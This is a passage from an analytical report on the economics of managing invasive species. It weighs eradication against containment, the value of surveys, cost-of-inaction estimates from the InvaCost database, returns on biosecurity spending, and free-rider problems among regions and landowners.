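It may also be more useful to study whether eradication works than how far the invader has spread. In the model, eradication needs roughly an even chance of success to be worth trying, and at the limit of 777 hectares that chance is 47 per cent. Moore and colleagues put it at 90 per cent for 310 hectares, relying partly on expert opinion. But in the Californian record they cite, only about 25 per cent of campaigns against weeds covering 100 to 1,000 hectares succeeded. They point out that many of those weeds were small and hard to see, whereas acacias are conspicuous, but nobody had yet completed an eradication of an Australian acacia anywhere. If the Californian rate applied on Table Mountain, containment would probably be the better choice even if the invader were known to cover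 310 hectares. Moore and colleagues accept that uncertainty about whether the methods work could matter at least as much as uncertainty about extent. A manager might therefore learn more from a few seasons of trial clearing than from a better map.

### Good years and bad years

Even a manager who knows an invasion's present extent cannot be sure of next year's, because growth varies with the weather. Olson and Roy studied this in a separate 2002 paper. They assumed that a random disturbance speeds up or slows the invasion each year and that the cost of control does not depend on the invasion's size. According to Olson (2006), in *The Economics of Terrestrial Invasive Species*, whether eradication is optimal depends critically on the disturbance that produces the slowest growth.

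The earlier test for removing one unit of a small invasion suggests why. There, removing a unit cost $1,000 now, or $1,143 in today's money after a year of 20 per cent growth. If a harsh winter shrinks the invader by 30 per cent instead, removing what is left costs $667. If damage is negligible, waiting is cheaper on average when more than 30 per cent of winters are harsh. If the invader grew faster than the discount rate even in its worst year, removal now would be cheaper whatever the odds of a harsh winter.

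A harsh winter can also help a campaign that is already under way. Olson cites the eradication of nutria, a large South American rodent, from the United Kingdom, where an unusual number of hard winters slowed breeding and killed young animals. A harsh winter helps less if the survivors are harder to find, a complication the 2002 model leaves out.

Weather can also spread an invader suddenly. In 1938 a hurricane blew the spongy moth across a barrier zone along the Hudson River. Hurricanes in 2004 and 2005 spread citrus canker, a disease of fruit trees, so widely in Florida that the US Department of Agriculture abandoned an eradication programme it had begun in 1996.

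The risk of a sudden escape can justify removing an invader that is not growing on average. *Optimal Management of an Annual Weed* (Baxter, Wilcox and colleagues, 2007) models a weed confined to one site, whose seed production varies randomly from year to year. The more seed it produces, the more likely it is to escape. At most densities, the best policy is to remove every plant that comes up. The exceptions are very sparse populations, where finding the last plants costs more than the risk justifies, and populations of tens of thousands of plants or more, where removal costs more than an escape would. Over a longer planning period, full removal is worthwhile across a wider range of densities, because a year with a high risk of escape becomes more likely. The case for immediate removal therefore depends on extreme years as well as the average, and a chance of very good years for the invader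 strengthens it while a chance of very poor ones weakens it.

### Deciding on beliefs

Baxter and colleagues assume that crews can see every adult plant. A partially observable model does not assume this. The manager never learns the true state of the invasion, and has to act on the probability of each state, estimated from signals that may be wrong.

Haight and Polasky (2010), in *Optimal control of an invasive species with imperfect information*, built a model of this kind with three levels of infestation. The manager assigns a probability to each level and chooses to do nothing, monitor, treat, or both monitor and treat. The manager then receives an imperfect signal of the infestation level, updates the probabilities, and chooses again. The solution gives the cheapest action for every possible set of probabilities.

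In this invented example, a site has no infestation, a light one or a heavy one. Treatment costs $100,000 and always works. The expected cost of leaving an infestation untreated is $300,000 if it is light and $2 million if it is heavy. A survey detects a light infestation 50% of the time and a heavy one 90% of the time. Each year, an untreated light infestation has a 10% chance of becoming heavy.

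| | Before any survey | After a survey that finds nothing | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infestation | 60% | 79% | 79% |
| Light | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| Heavy | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Expected cost of not treating | $290,000 | $86,000 | $119,000 |

The manager gets the second column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance that a survey would find nothing at that level, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Treating the site is initially cheaper than leaving it, but after a clear survey leaving it is cheaper. A year later treatment is worthwhile again, even though nobody has seen a plant, because any infestation the survey missed has had time to grow.

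The first survey is worth $11,000, compared with $60,000 for perfect knowledge. A second survey a year later is worth about $55,000, because the choice between treating and not treating is much closer by then and a clear result saves far more. Similarly, a survey of the acacia is worth most near the limit for eradication. The $55,000 figure assumes that the second survey has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed. If the invader is present only as buried seed, both surveys will miss it.

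*Optimally managing under imperfect detection* applies the same method to branched broomrape, a parasitic weed that was the target of a national eradication campaign in South Australia. It finds that the better choice between a cheap, less effective treatment and an expensive, more effective one depends on how likely the weed is to be present. A manager who assumes the weed is absent because a survey didn't find it may waste money on the wrong treatment.

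These models quickly become hard to solve as the number of possible states grows, so most of them divide an invasion into a few levels instead of mapping it. Waring, Somers and colleagues add that the existing tools are often difficult to interpret or limited to one case. For most agencies, the models are probably useful mainly as a source of rules of thumb, such as searching again when two actions seem almost equally good.

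### Acting first or surveying first

Sun and colleagues argue that agencies should act on incomplete records as a precaution, because an invader can spread too far to eradicate while they wait for proof. Their evidence supports acting sooner, but not necessarily attempting eradication. If the invader has probably spread well beyond its recorded extent, eradication is more likely to fail, and in the acacia model this shifts the recommended response towards containment.

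Cacho recommends containing an invasion at once, as far as possible, while finding out whether eradication is feasible. This suits the acacia because eradicating it also requires stopping its spread, so early work at the edge is useful whichever goal the manager later chooses. With Moore and colleagues' figures, searching a 100-metre strip around 310 hectares costs only about 30,000 rand a year, compared with about 410,000 for a year of eradication.

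Crews cannot hold the edge of an invasion until they have found it. A strip around the known 310 hectares does nothing about shrubs already growing outside it. The first season's containment therefore has to be partly a survey, with crews searching outwards from the known plants and removing what they find. For a visible, slow-spreading shrub, this means managers have much less need to choose between acting and surveying.

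A separate survey is easier to justify when the treatment does serious harm. To eradicate the false mussel in Darwin, managers put chlorine and copper sulphate into three locked marinas, which killed everything in them. Cacho reports the view that the mussels would have done far more damage if left alone. But if the mussels had already spread into the open harbour, the poison would have killed the marinas' other marine life without eradicating them.

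## What have early action and delay been worth in practice?

The models in the earlier sections predict the cost of delay. Its actual cost is harder to measure because nobody can rerun an invasion with an earlier response. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened from records of what people spent and lost.

InvaCost, a database of published costs of invasive species, is the largest collection of these records. In August 2021 it held 13,123 entries. It separates damage costs, such as crop losses and medical care, from management costs, such as surveys and control.

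### A model of starting late

Ecologists have used InvaCost to estimate the "cost of inaction", which is the extra cost of damage and management together when management starts late. Their model begins with an S-shaped curve, but the curve shows accumulated damage instead of area. Yearly damage therefore rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. Spending on management rises and falls in the same way, starting after a delay. The total cost in any year is

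T = D − (E − 1)M.

D is the damage that would occur without management, M is management spending, and E is the management's efficiency, the damage each dollar averts. Management saves money if E is above 1. E can rise as methods improve or fall as, for example, mosquitoes become resistant to an insecticide. The formula holds until there is no damage left to avert.

The ecologists tested the model on *Aedes* mosquitoes, which carry dengue and other viruses. The damage records start in 1921 and the management records in 1976. According to the model, starting management in 1976 instead of 1969 cost an extra $4.57 billion, and never acting would have cost $32.3 billion more than starting in 1969. Most of that increase comes within a short period. Starting in 1973 would have added only 1 per cent of it, but starting in 1980 would have added half.

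These figures depend heavily on choices the modellers made. They assumed yearly damage eventually fades, but a weed that fills a district keeps doing the same damage every year. They acknowledge that costs may never level off, and that the recent levelling in the records could reflect publication delays.

The modellers also partly constructed the early part of the curve. Of the 74 damage figures for the first 73 years, 70 were repeated values, produced when the database's software spread multi-year totals evenly. The modellers replaced them with a series that has the same total, $0.23 billion, but grows by a constant percentage each year. They chose 1969 for comparison because it was the first year in which damage exceeded the estimated starting cost of management, about $0.11 million. If the same total were spread evenly, damage would be about $3 million a year from 1921 and would exceed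 that starting cost from the outset.

A more serious problem is how they add up the cost of delay. In the model, a late start moves the programme to later years without changing its size or efficiency. Suppose a programme saves $1 million a year, after its own costs, for ten years. If it starts five years late, it misses five years of savings at the beginning and gains five at the end, so the total is the same before discounting. But the modellers count only the years in which starting late costs more and set the others to zero, so they would report a loss of $5 million.

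Their invented example fits this explanation. The losses they report for delays of 0.4, 22 and 40 years closely match what this one-sided sum gives for a programme that is moved in time but otherwise unchanged. So within the model, $4.57 billion is an upper limit on the net cost of the seven years.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of early action. D follows the same path whenever management begins, so in the model, killing mosquitoes in 1969 prevents damage at the time but doesn't slow their spread to the next city. In the weed example at the start of this report, early clearing paid so well because it prevented later spread. The true cost of the delay could therefore be higher or lower than $4.57 billion.

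### Forecasts from cost records alone

A later version of the approach needs only records of damage costs. Ahmed, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species*, assume that the population grows logistically and that accumulated damage follows one of five curves as population density rises. They then find the growth rate, starting density and damage curve that best fit those records.

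Applied to five mammals in Japan, this method shows that costs surge about 40 to 80 years after a species is first recorded. For four of the five, 90 per cent of the long-term damage occurs within another 14 to 20 years. The masked palm civet has the highest projected cost, with accumulated damage rising from $57 million at the last report to $83 million by 2050.

| Species | First record in Japan | First cost record | Estimated start of surge |
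|---|---|---|---|
| Pallas's squirrel | 1935 | 2001 | 2005 |
| Small Indian mongoose | 1910 | 2000 | 1988 |
| Nutria | 1939 | 2000 | 2001 |
| Masked palm civet | 1943 | 2000 | 2005 |
| Raccoon | 1962 | 2000 | 2006 |

Four of the surges start within six years of the first cost record, although the first sightings of those species span 27 years. All the costs come from a single publication. The most likely explanation is that the accumulated total starts from zero when recording begins, so it appears to surge soon afterwards. The 40 to 80 years would then mostly reflect how long it took anyone to start publishing costs. The mongoose is the exception, but it has only nine years of data and its estimates are very uncertain.

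A test with random numbers supports the same conclusion. Ahmed and colleagues drew ten yearly costs at random between zero and $1 million and fitted the model to the running total. The adjusted R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.96. The model placed the start of a surge at year three and predicted that the total would level off at $11.3 million. But if costs averaged $500,000 a year with no trend, the total would pass $11.3 million in about 23 years and keep rising.

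This test seems to show that a close fit to accumulated costs is weak evidence for the forecast, although Ahmed and colleagues present it as evidence that the model can forecast costs from a few early records. They do warn that running totals inflate measures of fit, and that delays in noticing and reporting damage could produce apparent thresholds.

### A slow weed in New Zealand

Some invaders spread slowly enough that managers have decades to act. Chilean needle grass, *Nassella neesiana*, has sharp seeds that blind livestock and pierce their skin, which lowers the value of wool, hides and carcasses. Most of its seeds fall beneath the parent plant, and it travels long distances mainly when people move animals, hay and machinery. It turned up on one North Canterbury farm that had received sheep from an infested farm 200 kilometres away.

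*The cost of doing nothing about a sleeper weed* (Bourdôt and Buddenhagen, 2023) estimates what the grass would cost New Zealand if it were left to spread for 200 years. The grass covers about 3,100 of the 3.96 million hectares of suitable pasture. Farmers have to keep animals off infested land for three months a year while the grass seeds, which reduces their earnings by an assumed 25 per cent.

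Field records from 1987 to 2005 suggest that the grass would take 201 years to fill 90 per cent of the suitable pasture. Bourdôt and Buddenhagen also tried a spread time of 100 years, because a warmer climate may speed up the spread. The break-even figure is the most the country could spend each year to stop the spread without losing money.

| Discount rate | Loss, 201-year spread | Loss, 100-year spread | Break-even a year, 201-year spread | Break-even a year, 100-year spread |
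|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | NZ$192m | NZ$1,160m | NZ$5.3m | NZ$34.5m |
| 5% | NZ$32m | NZ$227m | NZ$1.2m | NZ$10.9m |
| 8% | NZ$10m | NZ$39m | NZ$0.3m | NZ$2.7m |

Raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 per cent cuts the loss from the slower spread by five-sixths, because most of the damage is more than a century away.

The break-even figures compare acting now with never acting, but the country could also act later. Using the same inputs, ten more years of spread would take the infestation from 3,100 hectares to about 4,900 at the slower rate or 7,900 at the faster one. If a programme then held the weed at that size, the delay would cost about NZ$4 million or NZ$10 million, respectively, in lost production, in present value at a 3 per cent discount rate. Holding the larger infestation would also cost more, and that extra expense could exceed the lost production.

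Olson and Roy's test for removing a small invasion gives a rough guide to whether waiting makes sense. While the grass is rare, it grows by about 5 per cent a year at the slower rate and 10 per cent at the faster one. Both rates exceed a 3 per cent discount rate, so removing the grass now would be cheaper than removing it later if the cost per hectare stayed the same. At a 5 per cent discount rate, delaying removal would add almost nothing to its cost if the grass grew at the slower rate.

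Bourdôt and Buddenhagen do not estimate the cost of a national programme, so their figures give no benefit-cost ratio. But they cite evidence that such a programme is feasible. In Australia, crews have eradicated the grass locally by using herbicide to stop it from seeding for seven to ten years.

### Prevention and delay worldwide

Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, used the InvaCost database to add up the costs of biological invasions since 1960. Counting only observed costs from sources classed as reliable, they found $95.3 billion in management spending and $1.131 trillion in damage. Of the management spending, $2.8 billion went on keeping species out and $72.7 billion on dealing with species that had already arrived, a ratio of 26 to 1. Including less reliable and extrapolated costs raised the damage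 to $5.1 trillion and lowered the ratio to 18 to 1.

A small prevention budget could mean that governments neglect prevention, or that prevention is cheap and works. Cuthbert and colleagues think success cannot be the whole explanation, because damage has grown faster than spending on management. But the gap may be smaller than it appears in the records. Only 24 of the 204 countries in the database reported any costs specifically for prevention, and a country that inspects cargo without publishing the cost appears to spend nothing.

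InvaCost has other limitations. North America and Oceania account for 84 per cent of the recorded management spending. The database covers 22 languages but misses many African and Asian ones. The same work can cost much more in one country than in another because wages differ. Recorded damage was higher in countries where more publications reported on it, which suggests that the totals partly measure research effort.

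On average, the first record of management came 10.7 years after the first record of damage. Cuthbert and colleagues use the same cost-of-inaction model to estimate that this delay cost an extra $1.25 trillion. They also estimate that each dollar of management averted $53.50 of damage.

Neither estimate is secure. The model behind the $1.25 trillion figure was fitted to recorded costs as if management had been immediate, although the real programmes had started late. A delay of 10.7 years was then added, so the figure is closer to the cost of a second delay on top of the real one. It is also a one-sided sum, like the mosquito figure.

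The $53.50 figure is also hard to reconcile with the model's totals. In the model, $158 billion of spending reduces damage from $4.87 trillion to $1.29 trillion, which is about $23 averted per dollar. At $53.50 per dollar, the same spending would have averted $8.5 trillion, more than all the damage in the model. The discrepancy probably arises because the modelled spending in some years was more than enough to eliminate the damage, so part of it achieved nothing.

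Cuthbert and colleagues also compared countries and decades more directly, and found no significant relationship between damage and how long a country had been managing its invaders. This is only weak evidence against early action, because places with worse invasions may have started earlier and published more. But it means the trillion-dollar saving comes from the model, not from an observed difference between early and late starters.

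### Ballast water and marine pests

Ships carry marine animals and algae around the world in their ballast water, which keeps the ships stable when they have little cargo. Exchanging this water at sea removes most of these organisms before a ship reaches port. In *A Comparison of the Costs and Effectiveness of Prevention, Eradication, Containment*, written for the Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics and Sciences (ABARES), Arthur, Summerson and Mazur (2015) compared ballast water exchange with eradicating pests after they arrive in Australia and with living with them.

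In the main example, a harmful pest would establish about once every twelve years (0.08 a year) without any action, and each would do $1 billion of damage in present value. Exchanging ballast water costs $37 million a year and stops 90 per cent of these pests. An eradication attempt costs $20 million and has a 20 per cent chance of success. The table shows the average yearly cost of each policy in Australian dollars.

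| Policy | Spending | Damage from pests that still establish | Total | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live with all pests | 0 | $80m | $80m | – |
| Eradication only | $1.6m | $64m | $65.6m | 10 |
| Prevention only | $37m | $8m | $45m | 1.95 |
| Prevention, then eradication | $37.2m | $6.4m | $43.6m | 1.98 |

Eradication has a benefit-cost ratio five times as high as prevention's, yet prevention leaves the country $20.6 million a year better off. The eradication programme gets a high return on the little it spends, but four out of five pests survive. Arthur and colleagues consider the ratio a poor basis for choosing between the two because it leaves out the damage those surviving pests cause.

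The ratios also change sharply with the inputs. If each pest does $500 million of damage instead of $1 billion, the ratio for prevention falls to 0.97, so prevention loses money. But shipping companies pay nearly all of the $37 million. Counting only the $0.8 million a year that the government spends checking compliance raises the ratio to 45. With the same $500 million of damage, the ratio for eradication is 5 if one attempt in five succeeds and 1.25 if one in twenty does.

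Nobody knows the true rate of arrival either. Biologists count a new marine species in the year someone finds it, so better surveys can make arrivals look more frequent than they are. So far, few marine pests with obviously severe effects appear to have established in Australia. Arthur and colleagues conclude that if the average cost of living with marine pests is also low, the cheapest policy may be to live with all of them. They generally favour prevention, with eradication as a backup, if pests turn out to be expensive.

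### Why past eradications look better than future ones

The assumed success rate for eradication, 5 to 20 per cent, looks low compared with the published record. Arthur and colleagues cite a collection of 143 attempts to eradicate aquatic invaders, of which 52 per cent succeeded. Using that rate in their main example would raise the ratio for eradication from 10 to 26, close to the Victorian Government's figure of 25.

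That would be a mistake for a typical marine pest. Agencies tend to attempt eradication where it looks feasible, and they may not publish their failures. The collection also counts Darwin's false mussel campaign, described in the previous section, as three successes because crews cleared three areas.

Estimates for hypothetical invasions by the same mussel show how favourable the conditions in Darwin were. Now that the methods exist, eradicating it from a closed marina in Darwin would cost about $0.2 million, compared with $42.5 million for one of the city's commercial wharves and $118.3 million for a large open-water marina in Cairns. The average cost and success rate of past campaigns are therefore a poor guide to an invasion in open water.

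Single success stories are even more selective. Cuthbert and colleagues describe a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport that cost about NZ$1.4 million to remove. The estimated damage if the ants had established was at least NZ$318 million a year, so one year of averted damage would repay the cost 227 times. But this assumes that the colony would otherwise have spread widely enough to do that damage, and some small colonies die out on their own. Cuthbert and colleagues present the removal as proactive spending before an invasion, but it counts as eradication on the invasion curve because the ants had already arrived.

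### How the returns compare with the curve

The table lists these estimates alongside the Victorian ratios and figures from earlier sections. It also includes an estimate for Australia's whole biosecurity system, which covers border checks, surveillance and responses to outbreaks. Bland and colleagues report that simulated damage over 50 years was A$672 billion without the system and A$347 billion with it. The system costs about A$10 billion over the same period. All three figures are present values.

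| Programme | Return per dollar | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion curve, prevention | 100 | No source given |
| Invasion curve, eradication | 25 | No source given |
| Ballast-water exchange, Australia | 1–2, or 45 counting only government costs | Scenario calculation |
| Eradication of marine pests, Australia | 1.25–10 | Scenario calculation |
| Beetle traps at New Zealand ports | 90 for the first 50 traps, 6–7 for all 10,000 | Forecast |
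| Control of new crop weeds, New South Wales | 7–624 | Forecast |
| Removal of a fire ant colony, Auckland | 227 for each year of damage averted | Actual cost, forecast damage |
| Australia's whole biosecurity system | 30 (range 15–45) | Simulation |
| All recorded management worldwide | 53.5 as published, about 23 from the model's totals | Model fitted to cost records |
| Biological control of weeds, Australia | 23 | Assessment of past programmes |

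Almost all of these estimates are above 1, and several are above 20, so there is reasonable support for the general claim that early spending can pay well. The drop from 100 for prevention to 25 for eradication is not well supported, because returns vary more within each type of response than between types, and eradication usually has a higher return than prevention in the ABARES comparison.

Most of the figures are forecasts or simulations. Analysts compare a programme with an invasion that did not happen, or had not happened yet, so they have to assume how it would have spread. The assessment of biological control is a retrospective study of actual programmes, but it also relies on an estimate of what the weeds would have done without them. The figures are probably somewhat selective too, since analysts are more likely to publish on programmes with striking returns.

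### The return on the next dollar

The return on additional spending can be far below the average return, even when that average is accurate. At New Zealand's ports, the full trapping programme returns $6 to $7 per dollar spent, but going from 1,000 traps to 10,000 adds $73 million of net benefit for roughly $40–50 million of extra spending, a return of $2 to $3 per extra dollar.

Kompas, Chu and colleagues (2019) treat biosecurity spending as a portfolio problem, in which one budget has to cover several threats and several measures against each. The last dollar spent on each measure against each threat should return the same amount. If a dollar returned $8 on inspection and $1 on eradication, moving a dollar from eradication to inspection would gain $7.

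Suppose an agency has $6 million and three possible programmes. The table gives invented figures for the damage that each successive $1 million would avert.

| | Inspection | Surveillance | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1m | $9m | $20m | $40m |
| Second $1m | $8m | $8m | $5m |
| Third $1m | $7m | $3m | $1m |
| Average return per dollar | 8 | 10.3 | 15.3 |

An agency that ranked the programmes by their average returns would fully fund eradication and surveillance, and avert $77 million of damage. The best split puts $3 million into inspection, $2 million into surveillance and $1 million into eradication, which averts $92 million. Inspection gets half the money despite having the lowest average return, because its return falls so slowly as spending rises.

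The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the global figures. Spending 26 times as much after invasions as on prevention might be far too much or about right, depending on what another dollar would achieve in each. An average return of 30 on Australia's biosecurity system does not mean that another dollar would return $30. Bland and colleagues expect returns to diminish for most biosecurity activities, because agencies tend to do the easiest work first. They also cite an official forecast that even tripling investment by 2025 would not have kept the remaining risk at its 2014–15 level. Growing trade and travel can therefore justify a larger budget, but how much larger depends on the damage the extra money would avert.

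A real portfolio is more complicated than the table because the programmes affect one another. Spending on quarantine and surveillance influences both the cost of eradication and its chance of success, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-effective portfolio allocation across quarantine, surveillance and eradication using info-gap theory*.

In the ballast-water example, eradication on its own saves Australia $14.4 million a year. Once ships exchange their ballast water, it saves only $1.4 million, because nine-tenths of the pests never establish and few are left to eradicate. The benefit-cost ratio of eradication is 10 in both cases. Prevention and eradication together save $36.4 million a year, which is less than the $49.4 million total from adding what each would save alone.

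Liu and colleagues use info-gap theory to look for a plan that still gives an acceptable result when the estimates behind it are badly wrong. This suits biosecurity, where the plan that looks best may depend on a damage figure that nobody has measured. The first 50 beetle traps would probably pass such a test, since they would break even if they averted only a ninetieth of the expected damage. Ballast-water exchange has much less margin for error. At $37 million a year, it loses money if the average pest does less than about $514 million of damage, and Arthur and colleagues estimate that damage at anywhere from $4 million to $1 billion.

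## Does split responsibility lead to too little spending?

One agency manages the portfolio in the previous section and counts every cost and benefit. Few invasions are managed this way. Weeds and insects cross the boundaries between farms, counties and countries, so anyone who controls them on one side also protects people on the other side who pay nothing. The plan with the lowest total cost may therefore not be the cheapest for any single party.

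### Two regions

Suppose a weed does $1 million of damage a year in any region it occupies. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that damage has a present value of $21 million if it starts now and $20 million if it starts next year. The weed is in North and will reach South next year. Clearing North costs $30 million and saves the two regions $41 million. North's own share of the saving is only $21 million, so North leaves the weed alone. South would gain from contributing anything up to $20 million, and North needs only $9 million to break even. But South would gain most if North paid the full cost, so it has a reason to wait, which is known as the free-rider problem.

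Now suppose the weed is already in both regions, and each can clear its own land for $15 million. If only one does so, the weed spreads back from the other the next year. The table shows each region's total cost, including control and damage.

| | South clears | South does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| North clears | North $15m, South $15m | North $35m, South $21m |
| North does nothing | North $21m, South $35m | North $21m, South $21m |

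Joint eradication saves $12 million in total, but a region does worst if it clears alone. North should clear only if it is more than 70 per cent sure that South will. If there were ten regions and one region's failure to clear could let the invader back into all the others, each would need to be about 96 per cent sure that each of the others would clear. No region needs to subsidise another here, because each gains from clearing if the rest do too, but they lack assurance that the rest will.

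Economists call this a weakest-link public good. Perrings (2001), in *The economics of biological invasions*, compares it to the control of infectious disease, where everyone's protection depends on the least effective campaign. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, models prevention as a less extreme "weaker link" good, in which effort above the lowest level still helps, but by less and less. Whether clearing alone pays depends on how fast the invader comes back. In the example, it would pay if the weed took 26 years or more to return.

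Owners who decide separately do not always spend too little. *Private eradication of mobile public bads* (Costello, Querou and Tomini, 2017) finds that owners do less to control an invader when it is more mobile or their neighbours do less, but that all of them may choose to eradicate it if it does enough damage. If the weed in the first example did $2 million of damage a year, North would lose $42 million by leaving it, so it would pay the $30 million unprompted.

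### A planner and two separate regions

Boucekkine and colleagues built a fuller model of two regions, using an invader with an Allee threshold. Each region has two tools. Eradication removes a share v of the local population in each period, and prevention lets in only a fraction u of the animals that would otherwise cross from next door. The population of region i changes at the rate

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = f(x<sub>i</sub>) − u<sub>j</sub>mx<sub>i</sub> + u<sub>i</sub>mx<sub>j</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>.

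Here f is natural growth and m is the share of animals that would cross the border each period if nobody stopped them. The two middle terms are the animals leaving for region j and those arriving from it. Any animal that region j keeps out stays in region i.

Each region's cost in a period is

ηx² + α(1/u − 1) + β(1/(1 − v) − 1),

which adds up damage, prevention and eradication. Halving the arrivals costs α, cutting them by 90 per cent costs 9α, and stopping them completely would cost an infinite amount. A central planner minimises the two regions' combined cost. Separate regions each minimise their own, and the model looks for a pair of plans that neither region would want to change alone.

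A planner managing both regions never pays for prevention in both directions at once. Turning an animal back leaves it in the region it came from, so prevention is worthwhile only if one more animal would cost more in the region it is trying to enter. If the regions are identical, the planner uses no prevention. Regions that decide separately ignore the damage next door, so when control costs are low, both begin by paying to keep out each other's animals. Whether the regions are managed jointly or separately, each region's eradication effort responds mainly to its own animal population, while its prevention effort responds mainly to the population across the border.

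When the invader starts in only one region, in three of four runs the planner lets it spread to the second region and then removes it there. Preventing nearly all spread is expensive in this model, and a small new population is below the Allee threshold, so it tends to decline anyway.

| Where the invader starts | Damage | Control costs | Extra cost of acting separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions | High | Low | 6.7% |
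| Both regions | Low | Low | 5.9% |
| Both regions | High | High | 1.9% |
| Both regions | Low | High | 113% |
| One region, four variants | Varied | Low | 11.0–14.3% |

In the 113 per cent case, the planner eradicates the invader, while the separate regions let it grow to its natural limit. The model's settings suggest that this is because a region acting alone would have to remove more of the invader, and its neighbour would get about half the benefit. The invader never grows faster than about 7 per cent per period, so if both regions remove slightly more than that, it shrinks to the threshold and then dies out. A region acting alone would have to remove about 15 per cent, because two-fifths of each population crosses the open border every period.

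Boucekkine and colleagues conclude that cooperation lowers total cost and allows eradication from a wider range of starting sizes, and they recommend fast, coordinated action. Cooperation can't cost more in their model, because the planner could always copy what the separate regions do, so the size of the saving is more informative. It is modest in seven of the eight cases and large only in the one where cooperation determines whether the invader survives. For that case, they report only one outcome for the separate regions. If there is another in which both eradicate, as in the table for North and South, a credible promise might be enough to reach it.

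The claim that no later effort can succeed once the invader passes a certain size is too strong. In the runs where the planner succeeds, the population starts at three times the threshold. The model also has no new arrivals from outside the two regions, which makes eradication look more permanent than it often is.

### Two hundred and twenty-five landowners

Within a country, responsibility may be split among farmers. Epanchin-Niell and Wilen (2010), in *Cooperation, Spatial-Dynamic Externalities, and Invasive Species Management*, simulated a 15-by-15 grid of properties, each with its own owner, and a weed that starts on the central property and spreads to adjoining ones each year. Owners can pay yearly to protect a boundary or pay once to clear an infested property. The discount rate is 5 per cent.

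An owner acting alone protects the property only if protection costs less than one year's damage, and clears it of the invader only if clearing costs less than 21 years' damage. The table shows how these limits rise as more owners contribute, in multiples of one property's yearly damage, calculated from Epanchin-Niell and Wilen's decision rules.

| Who contributes | Highest yearly cost per boundary at which they contain the weed | Highest clearing cost at which they eradicate it |
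|---|---|---|
| Each owner alone | 1 | 21 |
| The infested owner and 4 neighbours | 1 | about 100 |
| The same, plus the next 8 owners | 2.9 | about 250 |
| All 225 owners | 41 | about 3,300 |

An owner whose land is already infested gains nothing from containing the weed and so pays nothing towards it. Owners further out would gain, but the later the weed would reach them, the less each is willing to pay. Together they would still pay a large amount because there are so many of them.

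Epanchin-Niell and Wilen conclude that a little cooperation prevents the most costly failures. Neglect wastes the most money when control is cheap relative to damage, and in those cases only a few neighbours need to contribute. The published version, *Individual and Cooperative Management of Invasive Species in Human-mediated Landscapes* (2015), adds that cooperation over a modest distance can achieve a fairly high share of the best possible result. But the table also shows that over a wide range of costs, from about 3 to 41 per boundary, a dozen neighbours would not contain the weed even though everyone together should.

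This gap grows with the area the weed could invade, since neighbours ignore distant land. It probably also grows as owners subdivide the land. Epanchin-Niell, Hufford and colleagues (2010), in *Controlling Invasive Species in Complex Social Landscapes*, point out that each manager then bears a smaller share of the total damage and has less reason to act. The simulation also makes cooperation easier than it is likely to be in practice, because its owners know one another's costs and can enforce any agreement.

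### Fifty-six countries

If the weakest link matters, we need to know which countries are weak. *Damage costs from invasive species exceed management expenditure* (Bradshaw, Hulme and colleagues, 2024) compared 56 nations using InvaCost records from 2000 to 2020. The records contained $1.578 trillion of damage and $147.5 billion of management spending, a ratio of almost 11 to 1. The researchers calculated this ratio for each country over three-year intervals, resampling the records to allow for uneven reporting, then took the median and tested which national characteristics predicted it.

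Countries that imported more per head had less damage per dollar of management. Imports per head were the best predictor, explaining 22 per cent of the variation between countries, while corruption, dependence on farming and scientific output each explained less than 10 per cent. Income per head was so closely tied to imports that the analysis could not separate the two, so the result may reflect wealth as much as trade.

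Bradshaw and colleagues read this as support for the view that management reduces damage. The ratio is poor evidence for that, because it falls whenever management spending rises, even if damage stays the same. Countries that spent more tended to record slightly more damage. Poorer countries may also keep fewer records of what they spend, which would inflate their ratios. A high ratio, like the global totals, does not prove underspending.

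The comparison makes it plausible that countries differ widely in their ability to pay for control. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that rich trading nations should fund control abroad in their own interest, because invaders reach them from neighbours that cannot afford control.

### Why a cautious manager may neglect prevention

Putting one authority in charge would end the split in responsibility, but that authority might still spend too little on prevention. *Take a risk* (Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues, 2007) models the same zebra mussels and power plant as Leung and colleagues, and varies how strongly the manager dislikes risk. In the model, one unit of prevention cuts the yearly chance of invasion by 90 per cent.

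In the simulation, a risk-averse manager did less prevention and more control than a risk-neutral one, who considered only average outcomes, although caution might seem to favour prevention. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the average yearly chance of invasion was 40 per cent higher under a moderately risk-averse manager than under a risk-neutral one, and 115 per cent higher under a highly risk-averse one.

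The reason is that money spent on prevention may achieve nothing, either because the mussels would never have come or because they come anyway. Control works on mussels that are already in the lake, so its benefit is more certain. A manager who cared only about the worst case would never pay for prevention, because the worst case is to pay for it and still be invaded.

The effect was smaller for fast-growing invaders, whose damage is more predictable, and weak risk aversion did not change the chance of invasion. Finnoff and colleagues chose the higher levels of risk aversion arbitrarily, so their simulation shows that caution can reduce prevention, but not that it does so in real agencies. Caution may also increase other spending, as Bogich and colleagues suggested for moth traps, which make a very large colony less likely.

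### Sharing the cost

The simplest remedy for the free-rider problem is to split the cost among those who benefit. If North and South divide the $30 million in proportion to the damage each avoids, North pays $15.4 million and South $14.6 million, and each saves more than $5 million. But both have a reason to understate their damage, and a region that expects its neighbours to help with eradication has less reason to keep the weed out.

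Bargains of this kind can also break down. *Cooperative Management of Invasive Species* (Cobourn, Amacher and Haight, 2019) models a town that pays an infested neighbour to slow an invader's spread. The neighbour must give up some of the benefits it gets from its trees or other host species. The bargain can produce the best overall result when the uninfested town has the stronger bargaining position, but short-term agreements are often unlikely to succeed. Cobourn and colleagues see a role for higher levels of government in making agreements last, even if the towns settle the details.

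For the weakest-link problem, Epanchin-Niell and Wilen suggest an assurance contract, in which owners make binding pledges that are collected only if the total is enough to fund the campaign. That way, no owner risks paying for a campaign that fails because others stayed out. They also suggest giving subsidies only to groups of neighbours who coordinate. Both become harder to arrange as the number of owners grows.

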